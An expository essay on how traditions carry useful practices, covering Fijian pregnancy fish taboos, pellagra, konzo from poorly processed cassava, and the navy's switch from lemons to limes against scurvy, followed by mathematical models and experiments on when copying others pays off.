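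Henrich and Henrich think selection keeps the taboos accurate because young women first learn from their families, which takes little effort, and then correct what they learned by watching respected older women. In two of the villages, 23% of mothers said they had learned from "wise women" and 31% from other elders. Villagers there largely agreed on who the wise women were, and one woman received 60 nominations. Older women and those known for their knowledge of medicinal plants received more nominations.

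In the third village, Bukama, no one mentioned wise women and only 8% mentioned elders, yet the taboos are much the same. Henrich and Henrich suggest that a luxury hotel, where about three quarters of the village's adults work, has changed what earns people respect, and they predict that Bukama's taboos will drift away from the useful set over the next few generations. That is a reasonable guess, but for now the taboos are still accurate, with no sign of the wise women who are supposed to keep them that way.

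Reports from elsewhere in the Pacific suggest that the taboos are old and widespread. In the early 1930s an ethnographer at the opposite end of Fiji recorded pregnancy taboos on turtle and moray eel under almost the same name. Bronisław Malinowski reported from New Guinea that pregnant women avoided fish that live in holes in the coral. People on the island of Tikopia ate moray eels for a long time after settling there, then stopped altogether. None of these reports includes evidence on whether poisoning fell, so they support only the finding about which fish people avoid, not the finding about health.

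### Selection, taste or insight?

To show that selection shaped a practice, researchers would need cases in which selection, taste and insight lead people to do different things. The bread is the easiest to arrange. Someone could offer Tukanoan cooks a quick way to get the same sourness and texture, such as a starter culture. Cooks who wait for the sake of taste should give up waiting, while cooks who wait because it is the proper way should carry on. (If the quick bread turned out to contain more cyanide, the experimenter would have to provide low-cyanide roots.)

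Comparing islands where the same fish differ in toxicity would help explain the Fijian taboos, since ciguatera varies from reef to reef. Taboos that selection has fitted to the local danger should be weaker where barracuda is safe, while taboos that people brought with them and never revised should be the same everywhere. This comparison would not rule out insight, because people on a dangerous reef also have more poisonings to learn from. The shark and turtle taboos would be more informative than the barracuda taboo, because villagers don't recognise sharks and turtles as poisonous.

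Tracking the taboos in Bukama over time could test why they are accurate. If women avoid these fish because they know the fish are dangerous, the taboos should survive as the wise women lose authority. If accuracy depends on learning from the right people, more women should start to avoid harmless fish or eat risky ones. Researchers would have to account for hotel wages, because women who can buy other food may forget a taboo on fish they no longer eat.

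The most direct evidence would show whom people copy and how the people they copy fare. Selection requires that women who keep the useful taboos do better in some way that others notice, and that others then imitate them. A reputation for knowing medicinal plants is a plausible but imperfect sign of good advice about fish. Researchers would have to follow families for years, recording which fish mothers ate, how their babies fared and whose advice younger women took. They would also have to separate taboos that prevent harm from those that people adopt by mistake, as when a baby falls ill for some other reason and the family blames the last unusual meal.

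## Scurvy, pellagra and cassava poisoning: procedures in changed conditions

Tukanoan cooks and Fijian mothers live where their procedures developed. When people move a crop to a new place, run short of food or change suppliers, they may lose a step or an ingredient without knowing it mattered. Doctors have counted the victims in several such cases, so the harm is easier to document than the benefit of a fish taboo.

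### Maize without the alkali

Many peoples of the Americas cooked maize in an alkaline solution, such as water mixed with wood ash or mineral lime. Maize contains niacin, a B vitamin, but much of it is chemically bound in a form the body can't use. Alkali breaks the bond. *Traditional Foods From Maize (Zea mays L.) in Europe* cites measurements in which the treatment freed between 8% and 65% of the niacin.

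The body can also make niacin from tryptophan, a building block of protein, so people who eat plenty of meat or milk hardly need to treat their maize. People who eat little except untreated maize can develop pellagra, which causes inflamed skin and diarrhoea and can lead to dementia and death.

Europeans adopted maize without the alkali treatment. They had no reason to expect trouble, since their own cereals needed no such step and pellagra was unknown in Europe before maize arrived. The first people to try the new grain probably ate it with other food and stayed well. Those who later depended on it fell ill, and by then few people would have thought to blame the omission of a cooking step used on another continent.

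The Spanish physician Gaspar Casal described pellagra in 1735, and it spread through Italy, France, central Europe, Romania and Turkey. *Pellagra* (1909), an article in *The Hospital*, reports that Italy had 22 special hospitals for the disease and that almost all their patients were peasants, who lived largely on maize. So people suspected maize, but one theory was that it contained a poison.

Doctors in the United States recorded about 3 million cases of pellagra and 100,000 deaths between 1906 and 1940, according to an Austrian history also called *Pellagra*. It attributes the disease to farmers switching from wheat and barley to maize around 1900 because maize yielded more. That can't be the whole explanation, because according to the 1909 article, South Carolina had already had pellagra for at least eighteen years. The history also gives 30,000 cases in South Carolina in 1912, with 40%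 of the patients dying. Those 12,000 deaths in one state in one year would be about an eighth of the national total for 34 years, so at least one of the figures is probably wrong.

In 1914 the US Public Health Service assigned Joseph Goldberger, a doctor who had worked on typhus and yellow fever, to investigate pellagra. He noticed that in orphanages and asylums, residents got the disease and staff did not. An infection should have reached the staff too, but they ate different food. When two orphanages and an old people's home replaced their maize-based meals with meat, milk and vegetables, the sick recovered and the healthy stayed well. Goldberger also recruited eleven prisoners who agreed to live on maize-based food in return for their release.

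*Balancing NAD+ deficits with nicotinamide riboside* reports that by 1915 his experiments had established that maize was not poisonous but that maize diets lacked something. Identifying the missing substance took two more decades. The biochemist Conrad Elvehjem and his colleagues reduced 400 grams of liver to 2.5 grams of a powder that cured the equivalent disease in dogs, and traced the effect to niacin.

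Food producers then added niacin to American grains and cereals, which almost ended endemic pellagra there, as *Pellagrous encephalopathy presenting as alcohol withdrawal delirium* recounts. About 180 years had passed between Casal's description and Goldberger's experiments. Once people knew what the alkali had been doing, they could provide niacin another way without bringing back the old procedure.

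This knowledge doesn't help people who don't get the added niacin. *Prevention and Control Strategies for Non-Communicable Disease* gives a doctor's first-hand account of treating pellagra in southwest Tanzania in the late 1970s. A vitamin injection costing a few pennies cured his patients within days. Many came back with the same symptoms a year later, at the end of the dry season, when stored maize was the only food left in their villages.

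### Cassava in Africa

The epidemics of paralysis Henrich mentions in African cassava-growing communities are outbreaks of konzo. People get it after a long period of eating badly processed bitter cassava and too little protein. Their legs become stiff and weak, usually within a week. The paralysis is permanent but doesn't get worse. In severe cases it affects the arms too. An Italian doctor named Trolli first described it in the Belgian Congo in the 1930s. The medical review *Konzo* counts 6,788 reported cases up to 2009.

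| Country | Before 1975 | 1975–1993 | 1994–2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic Republic of Congo | 1,237 | 919 | 1,303 |
| Mozambique | | 2,123 | 281 |
| Cameroon | | | 469 |
| Tanzania | | 121 | 238 |
| Central African Republic | | 16 | 81 |

These totals are small next to the 800 million people who eat cassava as a staple, but the cases are concentrated in certain areas. In those areas, konzo usually disables 1% to 5% of the population and sometimes as many as 20%, according to *Revisiting Konzo Risk Factors in Three Areas Differently Affected by Spastic Paraparesis*.

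Mozambique had a large outbreak in 1981. *Pattern and Epidemiology of Poisoning in the East African Region* reports that 34 in every 1,000 people in one village, Acordos de Lusaka, developed the disease that year. In August, the health ministry began sending nurses and sanitary workers around Nampula province by motorcycle and on foot to look for cases. The epidemic was over by the end of October.

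Hunger explains the timing of the cases better than the idea that Africans received cassava without learning how to process it, as Europeans had with maize. The rate in Acordos de Lusaka fell to 4 per 1,000 the next year, and a village that had never known how to process cassava would have had to learn very quickly. A family with nothing else to eat has a strong reason to shorten the soaking or drying, even if it knows the full procedure, and so does a family that needs to sell its roots soon. *World Health Organization estimates of the global and regional disease burden* reports that incorrect processing often happens during famine and war. We can't tell from the case counts how many cooks in 1981 were in a hurry and how many had never learned the procedure.

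Diet also matters because the body uses sulphur from protein to turn cyanide into thiocyanate, which is much less harmful and is excreted in urine. *Konzo prevention in six villages in the DRC* describes outbreaks in Mozambique, Congo and Tanzania where people of the same ethnic group living only five kilometres away had almost no konzo. They had fish from the sea or a lake, or animals from the forest, and presumably knew much the same recipes as their neighbours. A shortened procedure may therefore do little visible harm for years until the fish or meat runs out, and a cook who has taken shortcuts safely before has no warning.

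Researchers now understand the cause fairly well. They can estimate how much cyanide people have eaten by measuring thiocyanate in their urine, and konzo is more common in the months when more children have high levels. But doctors reported 2,372 cases between 1994 and 2009, long after Trolli's description. *Persistence of konzo epidemics in Kahemba, Democratic Republic of Congo* notes that most epidemics have followed a crisis that disrupted the food supply. A hungry family may be unable to wait several more days to eat, even if it understands the chemistry.

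### From lemons to limes

The British navy's remedy for scurvy had better evidence behind it than most traditions. Scurvy comes from a lack of vitamin C, which makes gums swell, teeth loosen and old wounds hurt again, and eventually kills the patient. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind divided twelve sailors with scurvy into pairs and gave each pair a different treatment. The two who got oranges and lemons improved fastest, and one was fit for duty after six days.

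*A brief history of vitamin C and its deficiency, scurvy* (Hemilä, 2022) points out that Lind thought the main cause of scurvy was moist air, not a lack of fruit. He argued against a physician named Bachstrom, who in 1734 had correctly blamed a lack of fresh vegetable food. Lind also devised a way to concentrate the juice by heating it, which destroyed much of the vitamin. According to the James Lind Library, a website on the history of fair tests in medicine, later observers found no benefit from the concentrate.

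The navy began issuing lemon juice in 1795, forty-two years after Lind published his results. The daily ration was an ounce of juice with an ounce and a half of sugar, starting after two weeks at sea. According to Harriette Chick's *Early Investigations of Scurvy and the Antiscorbutic Vitamin* (1953), the naval hospital at Haslar admitted 1,457 scurvy patients in 1780 and only two in the five years from 1806 to 1810.

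A popular explanation for why the juice worked was its acid. In 1800 the naval physician Thomas Trotter wrote in a letter, published as *Dr. Trotter, on Citric Acid*, that crystals of citric acid cured scurvy as well as fresh fruit did. Lind's trial had already given some reason for doubt. Two of his patients took vinegar and two took elixir of vitriol, which contains sulphuric acid, and neither pair did as well as the men who ate fruit. But with only two men in each group, the trial couldn't settle the question.

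Around 1860 the Admiralty replaced Mediterranean lemons with West Indian limes. According to a 2010 essay on Maciej Cegłowski's website Idle Words, the main reason was a wish to buy from British plantations. The essay adds that limes are more acidic, so anyone who thought acid prevented scurvy would have expected them to work even better. Sailors and officials also called the juice of either fruit "lime juice", which made the substitution look smaller than it was.

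Chick, Hume and colleagues later tested both juices on animals (*The relative content of antiscorbutic principle in limes and lemons*, 1918). Fresh lime juice was about a quarter as potent as fresh lemon juice. Preserved lime juice, the kind sailors drank, was useless.

Nobody noticed a difference when lime juice replaced lemon juice in 1860, because scurvy takes four to eight months on a poor diet to appear. Steamships had shortened most voyages, and sailors ate better on land. A crew at sea for two months would stay free of scurvy with lemon juice, lime juice or no juice at all, so the absence of scurvy on most ships was no evidence that the ration worked.

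Polar expeditions were the exception, because their crews spent years away from fresh food. In 1875 George Nares led an expedition towards the North Pole with plenty of lime juice, but his men had severe scurvy by the end of their first Arctic winter. An official inquiry could not explain it. An earlier ship, the *Investigator*, had gone to the Arctic in 1850 with lemon juice and stayed free of scurvy for more than two years, but its surgeon, Alexander Armstrong, gave most of the credit to other things. A summary of his book, *Naval Hygiene and Scurvy*, lists dry decks, clean bilges, flannel next to the skin and cheerfulness, which a band would greatly help.

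Other evidence seemed to show that juice did not prevent scurvy at all. On an expedition to Franz Josef Land in the 1890s, the party on land ate fresh bear meat, took no lime juice and stayed healthy. The ship's crew took lime juice every day, ate tinned and salted meat, and got scurvy. Doctors did not yet know that fresh meat contains some vitamin C, and several concluded that scurvy came from slightly tainted meat.

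The expedition's doctor, Reginald Koettlitz, later went to Antarctica with Robert Falcon Scott, whose expedition checked its tinned food carefully. *Nourishing food, clean air and exercise* (Armston-Sheret, 2024) reports that an inspector rejected 165 of the 450 cases from the main supplier, and that doctors on board sniffed or tasted each tin before the cook served it. Scurvy broke out anyway in 1902. Koettlitz blamed the tinned meat, while the junior doctor, Edward Wilson, suspected damp. Scott acted on both views at the same time, cleaning the ship and replacing the tinned meat with fresh seal.

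The men recovered, which seemed to support the theory of tainted meat. But Scott needed lighter food for sledge journeys, so he had seal meat boiled repeatedly to drive off the water. According to Idle Words, this also destroyed its vitamin C. Scott, Wilson and Ernest Shackleton developed scurvy on their journey south, and Shackleton nearly collapsed. Scott's last expedition relied on the same theory. Chick has little doubt that Scott and his companions had scurvy when they died in 1912, though Idle Words calls the evidence strong but circumstantial.

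Animal experiments and archival research corrected the mistake. In 1907 two Norwegian researchers, Axel Holst and Theodor Frölich, gave guinea pigs scurvy by feeding them only grain, and then protected others by adding fresh cabbage or fruit juice. Guinea pigs are among the few animals that cannot make their own vitamin C. During the First World War, nearly sixty years after the switch from lemons to limes, Chick and her colleagues used guinea pigs to compare foods. Their co-author Smith searched Admiralty records and found that the *Investigator* had carried lemons and the Nares expedition limes. Doctors generally accepted that scurvy was a vitamin deficiency by about 1920, although some held out until chemists isolated vitamin C in 1932, according to Guly's *The understanding of scurvy during the heroic age of Antarctic exploration* (2011).

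### Passing on the reasons

O'Madagain and Tomasello (2022) argue in *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* that passing on reasons as well as procedures generally helps. They imagine an apprentice who learns to wrap sinew around an arrow just below its stone tip. The sinew's main purpose is to stop the shaft from splitting, but it seems to be there to hold the tip on. Later the apprentice moves to a place where she has to use other materials. If she thinks the sinew was there to hold the tip, she may fit a copper ring, which holds the tip but lets the shaft split on the first impact. If her teacher explained the sinew's purpose, she will choose something that protects the shaft, such as a cloth wrap.

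They accept that a procedure nobody understands can keep working while conditions stay the same. Their claim is about what people do when they have to change something. They also think reasons help learners choose between techniques. Someone who sees several ways of tying up a canoe can ask each owner why they use theirs. One owner explains that her knot resists the pull of the tide but comes undone with a tug, and another says that his is easy. The learner can compare these explanations without risking a canoe by testing the knots in a storm.

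The navy's mistake resembles the copper ring. People had passed on a reason along with the lemon juice, and the reason was wrong, so the substitute kept the acid and lost the cure. This doesn't refute O'Madagain and Tomasello, who say that the advantage goes to communities with the most causally accurate reasons. But nobody in 1860 could see which reasons were accurate. A purchasing officer with no theory at all, who insisted on Sicilian lemons because they had always worked, would have done better. (Blind copying would have saved him only if he copied the fruit. If he had copied the instruction to serve "lime juice", he would have made the same mistake.)

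Their argument about choosing between techniques is weaker in this case. The theory of tainted meat was a good explanation by the standards of the time. It explained why men who ate bear stayed healthy and men who ate tinned food fell sick, and it resembled recent discoveries about bacteria. Anyone who compared explanations instead of testing remedies could reasonably have preferred it to an old belief in fruit juice, with serious consequences.

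A wrong reason can go unnoticed because it often leads to the same action as the right one. The scurvy theories differ only on some questions:

| Question | If acid cures scurvy | If tainted meat causes it | If vitamin C prevents it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can stored lime juice replace lemon juice? | Yes | It hardly matters | No |
| Does fresh seal meat help? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does seal meat still help after long boiling? | No | Yes, if it was fresh | No |

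Scott's theory and the correct one both implied that men on board ship should eat fresh seal. The theories differed in practice only on the sledges, where a mistake could kill. Acid does matter, because Holst and Frölich found that acidic juices keep their potency better than dried vegetables do. Trotter's explanation was therefore close enough to the truth to seem right to people who dealt mostly with lemons.

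Even an accurate reason can mislead people if it is incomplete. In the late nineteenth century, parents and doctors began heating cow's milk for babies to prevent infections. This did prevent infections, but it also destroyed the little vitamin C in the milk, and babies fed on it got scurvy. Babies now also get orange juice or another source of the vitamin.

The best support for O'Madagain and Tomasello comes from the years after 1907. Holst's laboratory discovered that dry peas, beans and grains can prevent scurvy once they sprout. Doctors used sprouted beans to cure mild scurvy in Serbia during the First World War, and after the war doctors in Vienna, who had no oranges, gave babies swede juice. Nobody had isolated vitamin C yet, but the researchers knew that fresh foods contained something that heating and drying could destroy, and they could test a substitute on guinea pigs before anyone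 relied on it.

They could even make a concentrated juice that prevented scurvy, which Lind had failed to do. In 1930–31 the explorer Augustine Courtauld lived alone in Greenland for seven months on food without vitamin C, apart from a daily dessertspoonful of concentrated lemon juice. He stayed in perfect health, and when he returned to England a test showed that the juice had kept its full strength.

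## Models of when copying pays, 1985 to 2022

The British sailors who drank lime juice in the 1870s were copying a ration that had worked with lemons. Copying saved the navy the trouble of a new trial, but nobody checked whether the old result still held. In their 1985 book *Culture and the Evolutionary Process*, the anthropologist Robert Boyd and the environmental scientist Peter Richerson modelled this trade-off mathematically. People who learn for themselves spend time and effort, and sometimes poison themselves. People who copy avoid most of that, but what they learn may be out of date if nobody has checked it recently.

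Boyd, Richerson and the modellers who followed them ask which way of learning would spread by natural selection. They measure success as fitness, roughly the number of offspring a person leaves, and assume that children inherit their parents' way of learning. *Why Culture is Common, but Cultural Evolution is Rare* (Boyd and Richerson, 1996) summarises their results from the 1980s. Selection favours people who leave copied behaviour as it is when learning alone takes a lot of effort or is error-prone, and when the environment varies, but not too much. Constant change makes the last generation's knowledge useless, while inborn behaviour is enough if conditions hardly ever change.

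### Copying the majority and copying the successful

A learner also has to choose whom to copy. The simplest rule is to copy somebody at random, so that her chance of acquiring the right behaviour equals the share of people around her who have it. McElreath, Wallin and Fasolo (2012), in *The Evolutionary Rationality of Social Learning*, compare this with rules that use more information. In their version of conformist bias, a learner looks at three people and prefers the majority's behaviour. With success-based copying, she looks at two people and copies the one who is doing better.

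Suppose there are two behaviours and a share $q$ of people have the right one. A learner who always follows the majority of three people gets it with probability $q^2(3-2q)$. A learner who copies the more successful of two people gets it with probability $1-(1-q)^2$, as long as she can see who is doing better.

| People who have the right behaviour | Copying at random | Copying the majority of three | Copying the better of two |
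|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 3% | 19% |
| 30% | 30% | 22% | 51% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 70% | 70% | 78% | 91% |
| 90% | 90% | 97% | 99% |

Following the majority helps when most people are right, because it protects a good practice from copying mistakes, but it hurts when most are wrong, because it holds back a better practice that only a few people have discovered. Success-based copying does better in every row, so it looks like the obvious choice.

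Copying works well when results are quick and public. *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* analyses contests in which programmers could reuse one another's code. Half of all entries were nearly identical to the current leader's, and only 3.8% consisted of at least 50% new lines.

The rule could backfire with bitter cassava. Henrich's imagined mother would seem the more successful cook for years before the chronic cyanide poisoning appeared, so a girl who copied whichever of two cooks seemed more successful would copy her. A girl who followed the majority would keep the full recipe as long as most cooks did. The last column of the table applies only if learners can see the results that matter in time to compare them.

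### Why copying may leave nobody better off

The anthropologist Rogers (1988) showed in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* that, contrary to a common assumption, the ability to learn from others can evolve by natural selection without making people fitter on average. He imagined a species, the snerdwump, in which some individuals learn for themselves and others copy a random member of the previous generation.

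In a simplified version, the right act has a payoff of 1 and a wrong act has a payoff of 0. Individuals who learn alone always find the right act, but learning reduces their payoff by 0.4, to 0.6. Copying doesn't reduce the payoff, but in each generation there is a 10% chance that the environment changes and everything the previous generation did becomes wrong.

Let $p$ be the share of people who copy and $x$ the chance that a copier is right. In the previous generation, all the lone learners were right, and so was a share $x$ of the copiers. A new copier is right if she picks one of these people and the environment has not changed since:

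$$x = 0.9\,\big[(1-p) + p\,x\big], \qquad\text{so}\qquad x = \frac{0.9\,(1-p)}{1-0.9\,p}.$$

The first copier in a population of lone learners is right 90% of the time. Her net benefit is 0.9, compared with 0.6 for the learners, so she leaves more offspring and copying spreads. When half the population copies, copiers are right 82% of the time, because some of them copy other copiers. If everybody copied, nobody would notice when the environment changed, and eventually everyone would be wrong.

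Copying stops spreading when copiers net 0.6, the same as people who learn alone. This happens when copiers are right 60% of the time. Setting $x = 0.6$ gives $p = 5/6$, so five in six people copy and the rest learn alone. Everyone then nets 0.6 on average, the same as if nobody copied.

This happens because a lone learner's payoff stays at 0.6 whatever other people do, and copiers multiply until their own payoff falls to the same level. Each new copier benefits from other people's discoveries but makes none, so the information available to everyone else becomes slightly more out of date. In the end, two thirds of the population are right, whereas everyone was right when all learned alone, and the effort that copiers save exactly makes up for the loss. *Model 18*, an online tutorial that simulates Rogers' argument, compares copiers to birds that follow other birds to food instead of looking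 for it.

The 60% is an average over good and bad times. If the share of copiers stays at five in six, no copier is right in the generation when the environment changes. If the environment then stays the same, 60% of copiers are right after five generations and 84% after ten. Copying works very well during a long stable period, and someone who studied the population then could easily conclude that tradition is wise.

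How often conditions change affects the number of copiers but not how well people do:

| Chance of change per generation | Share of people who copy | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | 0.6 |
| 5% | 92% | 0.6 |
| 10% | 83% | 0.6 |
| 20% | 63% | 0.6 |
| 30% | 36% | 0.6 |
| 40% or more | 0% | 0.6 |

At 40%, even the first copier would be right only 60% of the time, so copying could not get started.

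In Rogers' version, the environment has only two states, and a wrong act does as much harm as a right one does good. With the same penalty for learning and the same rate of change, his formula also gives five copiers in six. In his model, behaviour should fit local conditions well where learning on one's own is nearly as efficient as copying. It should fit poorly where copying is much easier, because people go on copying even when much of what they copy is out of date. Rogers thought this might explain why a simple model without culture predicted which foods the Aché of eastern Paraguay choose. The availability of food may change so quickly there that foragers have to judge for themselves. He expected models without culture to do badly with hunting techniques, which are hard to work out alone.

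He also calculated that for nine in ten people to copy while behaviour still tracked conditions closely, with a correlation of 0.9, the environment could change only about once in 162 generations, or nearly 4,700 years.

*Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making* describes economic models in which people experiment less when they can watch others do it, so the group explores too little. Economists call this free-riding. Several experiments have found that people do cut back in this way, but the overall evidence is mixed.

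Rogers thought it obvious that culture has helped people to live in many habitats, so he reasoned that something missing from his model must explain how. He suggested four possibilities. People might be more likely to copy those who are successful. Learners might be drawn to behaviour that works. People might improve what they copy before passing it on, so that its value builds up instead of decaying. And they might decide whether to copy or learn alone according to how good the available information is.

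### Copying first and checking afterwards

The best-known reply, *Critical social learning* (Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda 2007), takes up the last of these possibilities. It introduced the critical social learner, who copies first and works the problem out alone only if the copied behaviour fails. Each of Rogers' snerdwumps could either copy or learn alone, but most real learners can do both.

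With the numbers used above, suppose everyone is a critical social learner and always notices failure. Each generation ends up entirely right, so the next generation has only right behaviour to copy. Nine times in ten the environment has stayed the same, and copying gives a payoff of 1 for nothing. One time in ten it has changed, and everyone pays 0.4 to learn the new right act. The average is

$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (1 - 0.4) = 0.96,$$

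compared with 0.6 for lone learners. Critical learners do this well because they put fresh information back into the population whenever the old information fails. Even if the environment changed in every single generation, they would do no worse than lone learners, since they would simply learn alone each time.

Enquist and colleagues find that critical social learning always beats pure copying and usually beats learning alone. Once critical social learning is common, other strategies can't displace it unless copying is very inaccurate, the environment changes a great deal, or copying is much more burdensome than learning alone.

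Boyd and Richerson had used a similar learner in their 1996 paper. She watches $n$ people, copies the skill if one of them has it, and otherwise tries to learn it alone, which succeeds with probability $\delta$. Let $D$ be the value of the skill, $\gamma$ the chance that the environment changes, and $C_I$ and $C_S$ the costs of learning alone and by copying. The ability to copy spreads, and beats learning alone in any mixture of the two, if its own running cost $K$ is low enough:

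$$\big(1-(1-\delta)^n\big)\,(1-\gamma)\,\big[D(1-\delta) + C_I - C_S\big] > K.$$

The first factor is the chance that at least one of the $n$ people has the skill when everyone has had to learn it alone. The second is the chance that the skill is still useful, and the bracket is what the learner gains by copying it. Suppose $n = 5$, $D = 1$, the chance of change is 10%, and learning costs are equal. The ability to copy is worth less than 0.05 if only 1% of people can master the skill alone, because there is hardly ever anyone to copy, and also if 95% can, because hardly anyone needs to copy. If 30% can, it is worth 0.52. Boyd and Richerson use this to explain why few animals build up complex traditions. They argue that the hardest skills are the most worth copying, but the first animal able to copy them would find no others that had them.

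### When failure is hard to notice

A critical social learner has to know when the copied behaviour has failed. The following calculation is this reference's extension of the model, not a result from Enquist and colleagues. Suppose everyone copies first, as before, but people notice that their copied behaviour is wrong only 10% of the time. Those who notice lose 0.4 and find the right act, and the others carry on with the wrong one.

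Let $q$ be the average share of people who end up right. Copying gives the right act with probability $0.9q$, and 10% of the people it fails correct the mistake:

$$q = 0.9q + 0.1\,(1-0.9q), \qquad\text{so}\qquad q = \frac{0.1}{0.19} \approx 0.53.$$

About 5% of people learn alone in an average generation, and the effort this takes lowers the population's average payoff by 0.02, to about 0.51. That is less than the 0.6 people would get by ignoring one another.

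| Chance of noticing a failure | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.96 |
| 50% | 0.87 |
| 25% | 0.74 |
| 10% | 0.51 |
| 5% | 0.33 |

Critical learners who miss half of their failures still do much better than people who learn alone, but the advantage disappears when they notice only one failure in seven. Causally opaque practices whose harm arrives late are a problem for critical learners, because the chance of noticing a failure is then close to the lowest in the table. The chance was even lower on the navy's short voyages.

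If selection could act on a population at 0.51, lone learners would do better and spread. Once they made up one in eighteen of the population, they would supply enough fresh information to bring the average back to 0.6, the level of Rogers' snerdwumps, but not to 0.96.

The comparison with 0.6 also favors lone learners, because it assumes that everyone who investigates finds the right answer. Where nobody can see a practice fail, working it out alone should be hard too. If a lone learner succeeds only half the time, she nets 0.1, while people who copy and notice one failure in ten average 0.32. Copying is then much better, although everyone does badly.

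Late harm matters much less where conditions are stable. If the environment changes once in a hundred generations instead of once in ten, people who notice one failure in ten average 0.91. Trusting a recipe could therefore serve cooks in the Amazon well for centuries but fail them soon after the crop, the diet or the food supply changed.

### A tournament of copying strategies

Rogers and Enquist each compared a few simple strategies that they had devised. To test a wider range, Rendell, Boyd and colleagues (*Why Copy Others?*, 2010) offered a prize of 10,000 euros for the best set of instructions for a simulated creature. They received 104 entries, most from academics and three from high school students.

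The creatures lived in a world with 100 possible behaviours, like a row of 100 slot machines that pay different amounts. A few behaviours paid very well and most paid little. The payoffs could change at any time. In each round a creature made one of three moves:

- Innovate: learn a new behaviour, chosen at random, and its exact payoff.
- Observe: learn a behaviour that another creature is performing, with some error about the behaviour or its payoff.
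- Exploit: perform a behaviour it already knows and collect the payoff.

Every move took one round, so copying took as long as learning alone, and only exploiting earned a payoff. Creatures died at random, after 50 rounds on average. The offspring of other creatures replaced them, and creatures with higher average payoffs were more likely to be parents. The organisers first ran the strategies against one another in pairs, then ran the best ten together under a range of conditions.

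Most earlier theory had predicted a mixture of copying and individual learning, but the best strategies, including the winner, *discountmachine*, copied almost every time they learned. When the organisers rewrote *discountmachine* to learn only by innovating, it came last among the ten finalists. In a direct contest with the original, the rewritten version could establish itself only when each payoff had a 50% chance of changing every round.

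Copying's success was surprising because it often wasted a turn. In the first stage, 53% of Observe moves taught the creature nothing new, mostly because it already knew the behaviour it saw. Copying won anyway because a creature that knows several behaviours performs the one with the highest payoff, so that is the one others see. If a randomly chosen behaviour has an average payoff of 1, the tournament's payoff distribution gives an average of 1.5 for the better of two behaviours and about 2.3 for the best of five. When the organisers removed this filtering in extra simulations, copying did poorly.

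So a learner can benefit from copying at random if the people she copies have compared at least two options and kept the better one. For an inherited procedure, somebody must have been able to tell which version was better. The creatures could tell because they collected a payoff every time they used a behaviour. A cook who chose by taste between two ways of preparing bitter cassava might discard the safer one.

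The good strategies also knew when to learn. They spent few rounds learning, and concentrated those rounds in periods when payoffs had fallen, as critical social learners would. The top two entries also trusted old information less. If a behaviour paid $w$ when the creature last checked it $i$ rounds ago, the average behaviour pays $\bar w$, and each payoff changes with probability $p$ per round, they estimated its present value as

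$$w(1-p)^i + \bar w\,\big(1-(1-p)^i\big).$$

If a behaviour had a payoff of 10, the average payoff is 2 and each payoff has a 10% chance of changing per round, the behaviour's estimated payoff is 6.7 after five rounds and 3.0 after twenty. People who follow a tradition rarely know how long ago anyone last tested it, so they usually could not apply this formula.

The tournament also gave Rogers some support. When a single strategy filled the whole population, the winning strategies tended to earn less on average than lower-ranked ones. The winners had relied partly on discoveries made by creatures using other strategies. Alone, they could manage only because copying errors sometimes introduced new behaviours. When the organisers removed those errors, populations that relied entirely on copying could not keep up their payoffs.

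### People in a changing environment

Simulated creatures copy as programmed, but people may copy more or less than they should. In *The experimental evolution of human culture*, Morgan, Suchow and Griffiths (2022) therefore put 4,800 people into evolutionary simulations. They were testing the popular idea that humans evolved to rely on culture because the climate of the past two million years was unstable. Culture changes faster than genes, which supports this idea, but Rogers' model suggests that rapid change should favour learning for oneself over copying.

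Participants judged whether a picture of 80 dots contained more blue or more yellow. Lone learners saw the dots for one second, and nearly all could answer correctly. Copiers saw only what earlier participants had chosen. The right answer switched every ten generations, and nobody was told whether they had been right. The researchers ran 180 simulations, each with 40 people per generation for 40 generations. Whether participants in the next generation learned alone or copied depended on how well each type had done. Lone learners received a penalty, so copying was worthwhile if copiers were right a little more than half the time.

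The researchers varied what copiers could see. In two conditions, copiers could also pay a small fee to look at the dots. The table shows how often copiers were right if they did not look.

| What copiers saw | Right just after a change | Right nine generations later |
|---|---|---|
| One person's choice | 29% | 70% |
| 40 people's choices | 11% | 90% |
| 120 people's choices, from three generations | 11% | 89% |
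| 40 people's choices, with the option to look | 19% | 93% |
| 120 people's choices, with the option to look | 21% | 93% |

Seeing more people's choices made copiers more accurate in steady conditions and much less accurate after a change. Most participants were strongly conformist, although the researchers had told everyone who saw more than one choice that the right answer could change. When 90% of the previous generation had chosen blue, nearly everyone chose blue. This corrected the mistakes of the other 10% until blue became the wrong answer.

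Paying to look helped, but people did it late. In the generation when the answer changed, only 1% or 2% of copiers typically looked, because their predecessors were still almost unanimous and nothing seemed wrong. One generation later, when copiers could see 40 people who disagreed more than usual, about 15% looked. Disagreement was their only sign of failure. A real community whose members all followed an outdated custom would lack even that sign until some of them did something else.

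Copiers who saw a single choice went against it 14% of the time, some for no apparent reason. They were usually wrong while conditions were steady, but they kept the unpopular answer in circulation, so it was available when conditions changed. This worked because there were only two answers, so rejecting the wrong one meant choosing the right one. Someone who rejects a cassava recipe could choose any of many wrong alternatives.

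Morgan and colleagues conclude that people compromise between accurately passing on what they inherit and being flexible enough to change it. They left out success-based copying, which might have helped their populations recover, but they point out that in real life the results of a decision may be hard to see or slow to appear. Their participants also could not improve on what they copied. Anyone who looked at the dots could see the answer, which makes the experiment a poor guide to practices that nobody can work out alone.

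Several research groups, however, have found that people copy less than would maximise their payoffs, according to *Higher frequency of social learning in China than in the West*. The two findings are compatible if people prefer their own judgment when they have some evidence of their own, since Morgan's copiers usually had none. People may also learn how much to copy. *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies* reports that researchers have documented at least 26 copying strategies since the 1980s, and argues that a single general process of learning from rewards can explain key parts of this collection. If so, people should learn to trust majorities or successful individuals where doing so has been rewarded, and they would get little such training from practices whose results they never see.

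In Morgan's experiment, participants who saw three generations of choices gave the oldest generation almost as much weight as the most recent one. Their populations recovered more slowly after a change than populations that saw only the most recent generation. Old people can keep valuable knowledge alive, but Morgan and colleagues suggest that their memories may add to the danger when conditions change, unless they readily update what they know.

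## Harmful traditions and the case against trusting them, 1992 to 2026

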